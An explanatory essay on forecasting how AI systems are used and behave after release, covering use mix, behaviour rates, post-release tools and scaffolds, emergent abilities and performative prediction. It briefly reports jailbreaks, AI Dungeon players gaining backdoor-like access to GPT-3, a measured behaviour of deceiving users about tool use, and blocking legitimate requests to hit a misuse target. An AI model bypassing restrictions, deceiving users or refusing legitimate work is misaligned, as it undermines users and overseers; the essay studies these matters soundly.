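# Predicting how an AI system will be used when its capabilities change after release

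## What a deployment forecast predicts, and what changes after release

A deployment forecast predicts who will use an AI system, for what, and how the system will behave in those uses. Developers make such forecasts before or soon after a release to decide whether to release the system, to whom, and with what restrictions. Regulators need them to judge those decisions. A forecast can fail because users find uses that nobody planned. It can also fail because the system gains tools, software and updates after release, so that people are no longer using the system the developer tested.

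OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in November 2026. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two new models, Astra for a customer's hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI had concluded that both met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, according to safety report passages reprinted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. It released them with conditions. Tests had shown less resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions), so OpenAI adjusted the boundary at which both models refuse high-risk requests. It planned to offer a version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a smaller group of separately approved users.

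Capability tests alone cannot settle either choice. Where to put the boundary depends on how many people asking about software flaws want to repair them, how many want to exploit them, and how often a strict boundary would stop the first group from working. When OpenAI gave an earlier family of models to a limited group in June 2026, it wanted to learn whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still get ordinary work done, according to a company statement that appears in *GPT-5.6* (thezvi).

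A deployment forecast covers a whole system, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software. The model itself is the trained network, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. In *Path to Astra*, on the predecessor GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI judged that "with the right tools and access" the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A test of the model alone might have shown less capability. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, includes change over time in its definition of an AI system, since systems differ in how far they adapt after deployment.

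### The four quantities

Volume is how many people use the system and how much they use it, measured for instance in conversations a month. The use mix is the share of that total that goes to each kind of task, such as coding or personal advice. A behaviour rate is how often the system shows a given behaviour, here within one kind of use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked twenty such behaviours in ChatGPT, including sexual content that OpenAI disallows and deceiving the user about tool use, and reported some of the rates as cases per 100,000. Consequences are the effects of the behaviour on people.

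Volume, use mix and behaviour rates combine into an expected number of cases:

$$\text{expected cases} = \text{volume} \times \sum_{\text{uses}} \left(\text{share of use} \times \text{behaviour rate in that use}\right)$$

In this invented example, a system has 100 million conversations a month and sometimes gives a confident answer that could hurt someone who followed it. This unwanted behaviour is rare in coding and much more common in personal advice. The last two columns show the same system after some users have moved from other tasks to personal advice.

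| Use | Cases per 100,000 in that use | Share at release | Contribution | Later share | Later contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2 | 20% | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Personal advice | 40 | 5% | 2.00 | 15% | 6.00 |
| Everything else | 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 65% | 0.65 |
| All use | | 100% | 3.15 | 100% | 7.05 |

At release, the overall rate is 3.15 cases per 100,000 conversations, so with 100 million conversations a month the developer should expect 3,150 cases a month. After the shift, the rate is 7.05 per 100,000 and the expected count is 7,050 a month, although the model has not changed.

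Personal advice makes up 5% of use at release but produces nearly two thirds of the cases. Each percentage point of use that shifts from "everything else" to personal advice adds 0.39 cases per 100,000, or 390 cases a month. A forecast that misses the personal advice share by five points, with the difference going to "everything else", is therefore off by 1,950 cases a month, compared with 50 for the same error in the coding share. Forecasters should therefore focus on small uses with high case rates, which also have the least past data.

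An overall rate can also get worse while the model gets better. Suppose the developer halves the rate in personal advice, from 40 to 20 per 100,000, while personal advice triples as a share of use. The overall rate is then 4.05 per 100,000, and monthly cases rise from 3,150 to 4,050, even though the system does better in its worst use and no worse anywhere else. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same model very differently, so an audit based on one global figure needs careful handling when certain tasks tend to draw out bad behaviour.

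The formula leaves out consequences, so it counts a trivial case and a disastrous one the same. Weighting each use by severity would require evidence about what people did after the conversation ended, which conversation logs rarely contain. Some consequences also don't appear as individual cases that could be counted. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish primary effects, which are a model's immediate outputs, from secondary effects on daily life and work, and from tertiary effects that build up over longer periods, such as changes in productivity. In their example, a school worries that teachers and students will defer to a chatbot instead of using their own judgement. This dependence could grow even if every answer is fine and the measured behaviour rate is zero.

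### How a released system changes

A post-training enhancement is a technique that makes an already trained model more capable, such as a new tool, better prompting or light further training. Researchers can express its size as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Other changes after release affect who uses the system, or how it responds, without changing its capability.

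A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace the weights without renaming the product. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026) that OpenAI had begun to move ChatGPT to GPT-6.2, starting with paying subscribers. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.2 complied with the company's safety rules for teenagers 91–94% of the time, against 77–80% for GPT-6, so failures on those tests fell by more than half while the product name stayed the same. Model names are not much more reliable as labels. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, and two weeks later it published new safety evaluations as an "October 2026 update" in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A forecast should therefore state a version and a date as well as a name.

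The developer also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message, and can change it at any time. When Williams and colleagues compared rates of misbehaviour over time, they often found more variation within the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and its successor. They caution that OpenAI had updated system prompts and made other adjustments during that time, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, but a single rate per model would hide much of this variation whatever its cause.

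A developer can also change a system's capabilities by giving the model more computation per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computation, according to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, and OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it expects the difference to matter. That is reasonable for many behaviours, but it means the forecast for Pro otherwise relies on results from GPT-5.5.

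A developer only partly controls the scaffolds built around its model. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can carry out longer tasks. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026) describes one that OpenAI built, an "ultra" mode in which GPT-5.6 hands parts of complex work to sub-agents. But outside companies reach the same models through an API, which lets their own programs send requests, and they build scaffolds that OpenAI did not design and may never have tested. OpenAI can set terms of use and monitor the traffic, but it cannot list in advance what these companies will build.

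Tools and connectors can come from either side. On 27 October 2026, MacRumors reported that OpenAI had added plugins that let ChatGPT search and read a user's iCloud mail, send email, and schedule or change calendar events. An addition like this changes several terms of the formula at once. It creates a use whose share was close to zero. It makes possible behaviours with no historical rate, such as sending a message the user did not want sent. It also raises the stakes of each case, because a bad email does more damage once sent than as a draft.

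Memory, the information a system keeps between sessions, has a similar effect. In the ChatGPT update that iXBT describes, the system can offer to track a product's price and report when it falls, so it must retain the task after the conversation ends. A forecast that treats each conversation separately cannot easily represent behaviour that continues for weeks.

Price and access mainly affect the volume of use and the mix of uses. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came with API prices 50% lower, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). OpenAI said the savings would let teams give its coding agent more ambitious tasks, so it expected lower prices to change what people used the models for as well as how much they used them. In a staged release, a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence comes in. OpenAI moved GPT-5.6 from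 a small group of government-vetted partners to the public in about two weeks, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* reports. Access can also change without the developer choosing it. The same article reports that a US Department of Commerce directive barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the models stayed suspended from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

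Developers have the least control over third-party fine-tuning, in which someone else trains the model further on new data. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the data and refuse customers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as the makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek have done, it cannot take them back or see what others do with them. The standard example of third-party fine-tuning is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as general backdoor access to GPT-3. An estimate of the use mix that counted this customer under "games" would have missed these other uses, even though it classified the customer correctly.

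### Distribution shift and calibration

Even a system that doesn't change will receive inputs that differ from those its developer tested it on, a difference called distribution shift. Williams and colleagues list causes including new applications, world events, new third-party tools, and seasonal patterns of use. Releasing a more capable system is another cause, because people use it to try things they had given up on with the last one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) names this as a major concern with its own method, deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how the model will behave after release.

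Usage records are logs of real use that automated classifiers study in aggregate. They can reveal a shift between categories, but a shift within a category is harder to see. In the invented example, personal advice could stay at 5% of use while the questions change from career choices to medical emergencies. If the rate in that category doubled to 80 per 100,000, the overall rate would rise to 5.15, but a monthly chart of the use mix would stay flat.

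Calibration is how closely predicted rates or probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them should occur. For behaviour rates, Williams and colleagues treat calibration as a harder standard than directional accuracy, which requires only predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. They measure the error as a ratio. In OpenAI's example, if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of 1.5 times means the forecast was either 15 or 6.67 per 100,000.

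On that measure, the forecast of 3.15 in the invented example misses the later rate of 7.05 by a factor of 2.2. Every behaviour rate in the forecast was exactly right, so the whole error came from the use mix. Chance cannot explain the gap if the developer checks all 100 million conversations, because a count of about 3,150 independent cases would typically vary by only about 56. But in a sample of 100,000 conversations, the developer would expect about three cases, and anything from one to six would be unremarkable. A claim of good calibration for rare behaviours therefore needs a large sample to support it.

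### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast states what will happen under given conditions, such as "If the system stays as tested, and people use it as they did last month, the rate will be 3.15 per 100,000." An unconditional forecast must also account for the chance that the system or its use will change. Suppose the developer gives a 70% chance to the original mix of uses and 30% to the shift towards personal advice. The unconditional expected rate is 0.7 × 3.15 + 0.3 × 7.05, or 4.32 per 100,000, which makes 4,320 cases a month. Neither scenario would produce that number, so a developer deciding how many reviewers to hire should look at both scenarios as well as their average.

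The calculation is easy because the example allows only two futures and the rates in both are known. But before a new email connector is released, nobody has a rate for unwanted messages, and any probability assigned to "some tool we have not thought of" is close to a guess, so careful forecasters usually publish conditional forecasts. Williams and colleagues write that their estimates are "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution" and warn against reading them as evidence of robustness to step-changes in what a model can do.

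A conditional forecast isn't wrong when its condition fails, so a developer can defend almost any miss by pointing to a tool that arrived after the forecast was made. To prevent this, the developer can record the conditions before release (the version, the tools and the assumed mix of uses) and rerun the formula afterwards with the real mix. If the formula then gives 7.05 and the figure in the logs is also 7.05, the developer predicted the model's behaviour correctly but misjudged how people would use it. If the two figures still differ, either the behaviour rates were wrong or the system has changed since the developer tested it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release still needs an unconditional forecast, because the public will live with whatever the system becomes.

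## Theoretical reasons why use is hard to predict

Unconditional forecasts of this kind are probably hard to make well, for several general reasons. Models can gain specific abilities that their average performance did not indicate. Users invent new uses. The effects of a technology often become clear only once the technology is hard to change, and publishing a forecast can alter the events it describes. These arguments rest on assumptions that hold for only some AI systems.

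### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add training data, computation and parameters (the model's weights). Researchers call this curve a scaling law, and developers can use it to estimate how good a large model will be on average before training it.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that developers can predict a model's average performance across tasks but not which specific tasks it will be able to do. One of their examples is three-digit addition in GPT-3. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Someone extrapolating from the small models would have expected the largest to fail at these sums too. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather,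 where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a very small part of what a model does, so performance on it can rise sharply while the average barely changes.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, discussed further examples of such "emergent" abilities, where performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer consists of *L* tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, and errors are independent, then

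$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

If a correct answer requires five correct tokens and errors are independent, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The underlying skill improves in equal steps, but the score starts near zero and then rises steeply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will probably score zero on a test of fifty.

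When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps in its scores became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

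This reply only partly helps someone forecasting use. A person who needs a sum gains little from an answer with one wrong digit, such as 7,312 instead of 2,312, so an all-or-nothing metric may track usefulness better than a smooth one. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study measuring whether people judge outputs by thresholds. The smooth metric is still a good early warning, since a forecaster who sees *p* rising can estimate when whole answers will become reliable.

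If a system gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of such tasks without an error. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%. A tool added after release that catches nine out of ten errors could therefore make a new use practical while hardly changing the per-step score.

Some jumps in ability remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at intermediate points in training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. All three began to improve markedly only once loss had fallen below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), questions how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo decided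 what counts as a jump. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not count as one under their cut-off. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

Even a continuous score can be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the listed alternatives, the share fell to 40%, and scoring by accuracy lowered it further. A larger model may become more confident in the right answer and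 still choose wrongly, because its confidence in a wrong answer has grown even faster. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the model's confidence in the wrong answers.

Chance in training also adds uncertainty. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. When tested on 40-digit numbers, the runs at many model sizes split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. They found a similar split when they reset part of a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mix of news text and exam questions, and the split remained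 under a continuous metric. These are toy tasks and small models, and repeating the experiment hundreds of times on a frontier model would be too expensive. If the result carries over, though, a forecaster should give a probability that the next model will have an ability, instead of naming the size at which it will appear.

Researchers also disagree about how common irregular scaling is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. The same task could also look regular in one laboratory's setup and irregular in another's. Yet *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute. Both results can be right, because a curve that fits one team's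 carefully controlled training recipe may not fit another team's.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of the trouble with experiments on small models to poor tuning. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. This helps a developer compare two designs, but not predict what those capabilities will be. They add that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate loss to larger models.

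All of this work concerns the main training run, but a released system has also gone through post-training, the further training that follows it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which post-training often brought out latent abilities, so that models trained with similar compute differed widely. Even a perfect scaling law for the main run would not explain that variation.

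### Inputs nobody tried and uses nobody planned

The dispute over sudden jumps matters most to a developer forecasting from smaller or older models. Once the developer has the finished model, it can test three-digit addition directly, but only if it thinks to do so. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>400</sup> forms. Most would be gibberish, but no test suite could cover more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

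Ganguli and colleagues argue that an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to enter an input that reveals it, as AI Dungeon players did. In one experiment, they found that larger language models were better at recommending products or content, even with hardly any training data for that purpose.

People's requests are much less varied than the messages they could send. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a particular unusual use, a random sample of 300,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of missing it. A developer with access to past traffic can therefore find most existing uses if its classifiers recognise them, but not uses that people have yet to invent.

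Research on earlier technologies suggests that users will keep inventing new uses. In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), the MIT economist Eric von Hippel reported that users were the first to develop 77% of the important scientific instrument innovations he sampled. Part of his explanation is that a chemist knows what her laboratory needs, the manufacturer knows how to build instruments, and either kind of knowledge is costly to transfer. He calls such information "sticky". If he is right, a developer's list of expected uses will have gaps where users' needs are local and specialised.

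The pattern does not hold everywhere. In the same book, manufacturers made nearly all the innovations in tractor shovels, and users made only 6%. Von Hippel expects innovation to come from whoever stands to gain most from it, but it also matters how easily a product can be modified. Modifying a tractor shovel takes a workshop, while a user can turn a general chatbot to a new purpose by writing a paragraph, so language models should be closer to scientific instruments than to shovels. However, his figures count inventions and do not measure how much people used them.

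Later editions of Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* describe a related process he called reinvention, in which people change an innovation as they adopt it. Rogers considered reinvention more likely for tools with many possible applications, and he linked it to faster and more lasting adoption. This makes forecasting harder because some unplanned uses may also help a product spread, in which case the amount of use and the mix of uses would change together.

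User innovation is partly predictable, however. Von Hippel found that "lead users", who have a need before most of the market does and expect to benefit greatly from meeting it, often build early versions of what others later want. To anticipate how ordinary customers will use a system in a year, a developer could study how its most demanding customers use it now. This works less well for misuse, because people planning fraud have good reason to hide their innovations.

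### Evidence that arrives too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can easily change a technology when it is new, but cannot yet tell what needs changing. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the harm is plain, Collingridge argued, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A developer faces the same difficulty if it cannot foresee every use and plans to correct problems as they appear.

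Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control by the time they are known. AI systems differ most in how much control their developers keep. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change its instructions overnight or withdraw it. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, required no recall of a physical product. Control still gets harder as other businesses build on a model, because withdrawing it breaks their products too. The dilemma is much worse for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer gives up most of its control on the day it publishes the weights, when it knows least about how people will use them.

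Collingridge recommended decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, and technologies that left other options open, rather than better prediction. Supporters of anticipatory governance, which developed around nanotechnology in the 2000s, took a similar view. In *Understanding "Anticipatory Governance"* (2014), David Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction and calls for institutions to build a general capacity to respond by exploring several plausible futures, involving the public, and having social scientists work alongside engineers while designs can still change.

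An AI developer could, for example, set up incident reporting before release, or let a model draft emails some months before letting it send them. The developer can take either step without knowing which problem will appear. Both rely on evidence arriving before customers depend on the system, and on someone acting on it. If adoption takes weeks and a harm takes years to show, as the gradual loss of a skill might, even a well-prepared institution would learn of the harm too late.

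The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a different objection in *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology. He worried that people who discuss what would follow from a speculative development soon treat those consequences as needing attention now, and neglect existing problems. His objection has some force for AI, where the list of imaginable uses is endless. It is weaker against precautions such as incident reporting, which would also help with present problems.

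### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also fail because people believe it. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because businesses and consumers would react to them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

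An AI developer's forecast can also prompt changes that make it wrong. In an invented example, a developer is about to give its system an email tool. Tests suggest that without a safeguard the system will send 60 unwanted messages per 100,000 conversations that use the tool. The developer publishes this figure, and its alarmed managers add a confirmation step that cuts the rate to 5. Critics then conclude that the forecast was 12 times too high. But if the developer had forecast 5, the managers would not have added the step, and the rate would have been 60.

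Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, describe such cases with a response function *R*, which gives the outcome that follows from each published forecast. A forecast *f* is performatively stable if it comes true after publication:

$$f = R(f)$$

Suppose the managers add the confirmation step whenever the forecast is above 20. A forecast of 20 or less then leads to a rate of 60, and a higher forecast leads to a rate of 5. No forecast matches the rate it leads to, so no stable forecast exists.

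A gradual response gives a different result. Suppose the managers can buy more or less human checking, and the resulting rate is

$$R(f) = 60 - 0.5f$$

A forecast of 60 now produces a rate of 30. If the developer publishes 30 the next month, the managers relax and the rate rises to 45. Further updates give 37.5 and then 41.25, and the figures settle at 40, where the forecast matches the outcome. Émile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that such a forecast must exist if the outcome lies within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

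The developer may still fail to reach the stable forecast. If the managers reacted twice as strongly, so that *R*(*f*) = 60 − *f*, the stable forecast would be 30, but if the developer always published last month's rate, its forecasts would alternate between 60 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general result for predictive models that their owners keep retraining on new data. They call a model stable if no other model would predict better on the data that its use produces. Retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable model only if changes to the model affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

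A stable forecast also isn't always the most useful one. In the example with gradual checking, the accurate forecast of 40 unwanted messages per 100,000 results in 40, while the inaccurate forecast of 60 results in only 30. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it. Judging such warnings only by whether they come true would penalise the ones that prevented harm.

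*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always achieve calibration, even when responses to forecasts are abrupt, if they may choose their forecasts partly at random. With the managers who act only when the forecast is above 20, the developer could publish exactly 20 for 27% of releases and slightly more than 20 for the rest. Over many releases, the average outcome would be about 20, so the forecasts would look well calibrated to anyone who ignored the small difference between them. But chance would decide which releases got a safeguard. Perdomo stresses that such forecasts are often undesirable and can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

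The theory's basic framework assumes that publishing the same forecast twice has the same effect both times, but safeguards added in response to a forecast usually stay in place after the alarm has passed. The framework also deals mainly with models that make predictions about individuals, such as borrowers, whereas a deployment forecast is closer to the economists' case of one central forecast that many people read. A deployment forecast changes the outcome only if someone reads it and acts. A forecast of cyberattacks almost certainly has this effect, but a forecast of how many people will ask for recipes probably doesn't.

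A developer can avoid much of the problem by publishing a forecast for each case, 60 without the confirmation step and 5 with it. Readers can then react without making either forecast false. However, only one case will happen, so the other forecast remains untested unless the developer withholds the confirmation step from a random group of users, which may be hard to justify when the harm is serious.

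The developer could also make a forecast come true by changing what people do, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. For example, after promising a low rate of misuse, the developer might block many legitimate requests to meet the figure. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI forecaster whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. That would reduce its incentive to steer people, but they would still react to its forecasts.

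### Which limits more data would ease

More data would help most with measurement. Larger tests can detect an ability while its score is still close to zero, repeated training runs can show how much results depend on chance, and larger samples of real conversations can reveal rare uses. All three cost money, and repeated training may be too expensive for frontier models, but the theory doesn't rule them out.

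Collingridge's dilemma depends on when data arrive. Ten times as many records from the first week would not reveal a harm that takes a year to develop. A developer could gain more by slowing adoption or keeping its decisions reversible, to allow time for evidence to arrive.

Data about existing use cannot include a use that nobody has invented, though the behaviour of lead users may hint at it. Records from a system with a safeguard, however numerous, cannot show directly what would have happened without the safeguard. To learn that, the developer needs an experiment or a model of the system's behaviour that it trusts. The system's answers also influence what people ask it next, which makes the records weaker evidence.

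## Experiments on how much a released model can be improved

Before release, a developer can add a tool or a better scaffold to a finished model and measure how much more the system can do. The results help a forecaster estimate how much a system's abilities might change after release without a new training run.

### Five ways to improve a finished model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys early experiments of this kind and sorts post-training enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data.

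Tools can do work that a model does badly. Toolformer, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Prompting changes only the text the model receives, for instance by adding a few solved examples or getting the model to reason step by step (chain of thought). The LATS scaffold has the model write code, test it, reflect on what failed and go back to try another approach.

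A system can also generate many answers and choose one by taking the most common or by having a second model, called a verifier, rate them. Finally, a developer can fine-tune the model on better data. In one experiment, models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the solutions that worked.

### Compute-equivalent gain

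These techniques improve scores on different tests, and eight points on a maths test may represent more or less progress than eight points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into training compute, in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance *p\**.
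3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first.

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer's base model took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly 20 times as many. Yet Toolformer beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. On those benchmarks, adding tools therefore improved the model as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 20. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1% of the original training compute. On translation, Toolformer improved little even though it had a translator, so the equivalent multiple was about 1. The figure of 20 is rough because GPT-3 and Toolformer's base model differed in more than training compute.

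Researchers who know how scores rise with compute can estimate a gain directly. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points to a score, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = 10^{(p^* - p)/b}$$

Davidson and colleagues applied this reasoning to an experiment in which researchers trained a better verifier using people's judgements of each step in a model's maths solutions. The new verifier raised the score by 8 points. A 200-fold increase in compute had raised it by 20 points, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8.

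The formula also gives enormous gains when extra compute barely raises the score, because *b* is then close to zero. For Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark when the system also took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. The gain can't be calculated for tasks that no model could do without the enhancement, such as running a laboratory robot, because *C′* doesn't exist.

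The table gives one example of each type from the survey.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 or more on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffold | LATS | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
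| Choosing among answers | Verifier rating 100 solutions | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Better data | Self-written coding puzzles | Above 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarized these findings for policymakers as a roughly fivefold gain for under 1% of the compute. That summary is easy to misread, because each gain applies to a particular benchmark. More training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything, while giving it a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

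Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments, and researchers who invent a technique have reason to publish the benchmarks on which it does best. Some of the comparison models were also poorly trained for their size, which understated the benefit of extra compute and so overstated the benefit of the enhancements. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain of thought with models that were probably better trained, it fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets, partly because the tasks were less mathematical. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation was meaningless.

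The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it covers models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, whose developers had not trained them to reason at length or use tools. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they reply or call a tool, so much of what counted as an enhancement in 2023 is already built in. Adding the old gains to a current model's score would count some of them twice.

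### One model in several scaffolds

A modern coding agent cannot work without some scaffold, so recent experiments mostly compare scaffolds (also called harnesses) with one another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a large difference on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in late 2024 the best outside scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap has since shown signs of closing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less, scores were nearing the top of the benchmark, or scaffold builders had yet to catch up with the newest models.

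METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, found almost no difference in a more direct comparison. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Sceptics had suggested that METR's two general-purpose scaffolds made models look less capable than they were, because AI companies had put far more work into their own. In February 2026, METR therefore ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, their developers' own scaffolds. It then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%, though the difference for GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

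METR's tasks may have put Claude Code and Codex at a disadvantage. People mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had specialised for Codex, but it doubted that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon.

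In another analysis, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on several benchmarks and records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made a system about 100 times cheaper at the same accuracy. After accounting for benchmark and price, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in accuracy than the choice of model. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching from the leaderboard's general scaffold to a specialised one improved some models and made others worse. The study was preliminary. Claude Opus did the data analysis under the researchers' guidance, and most of the scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark.

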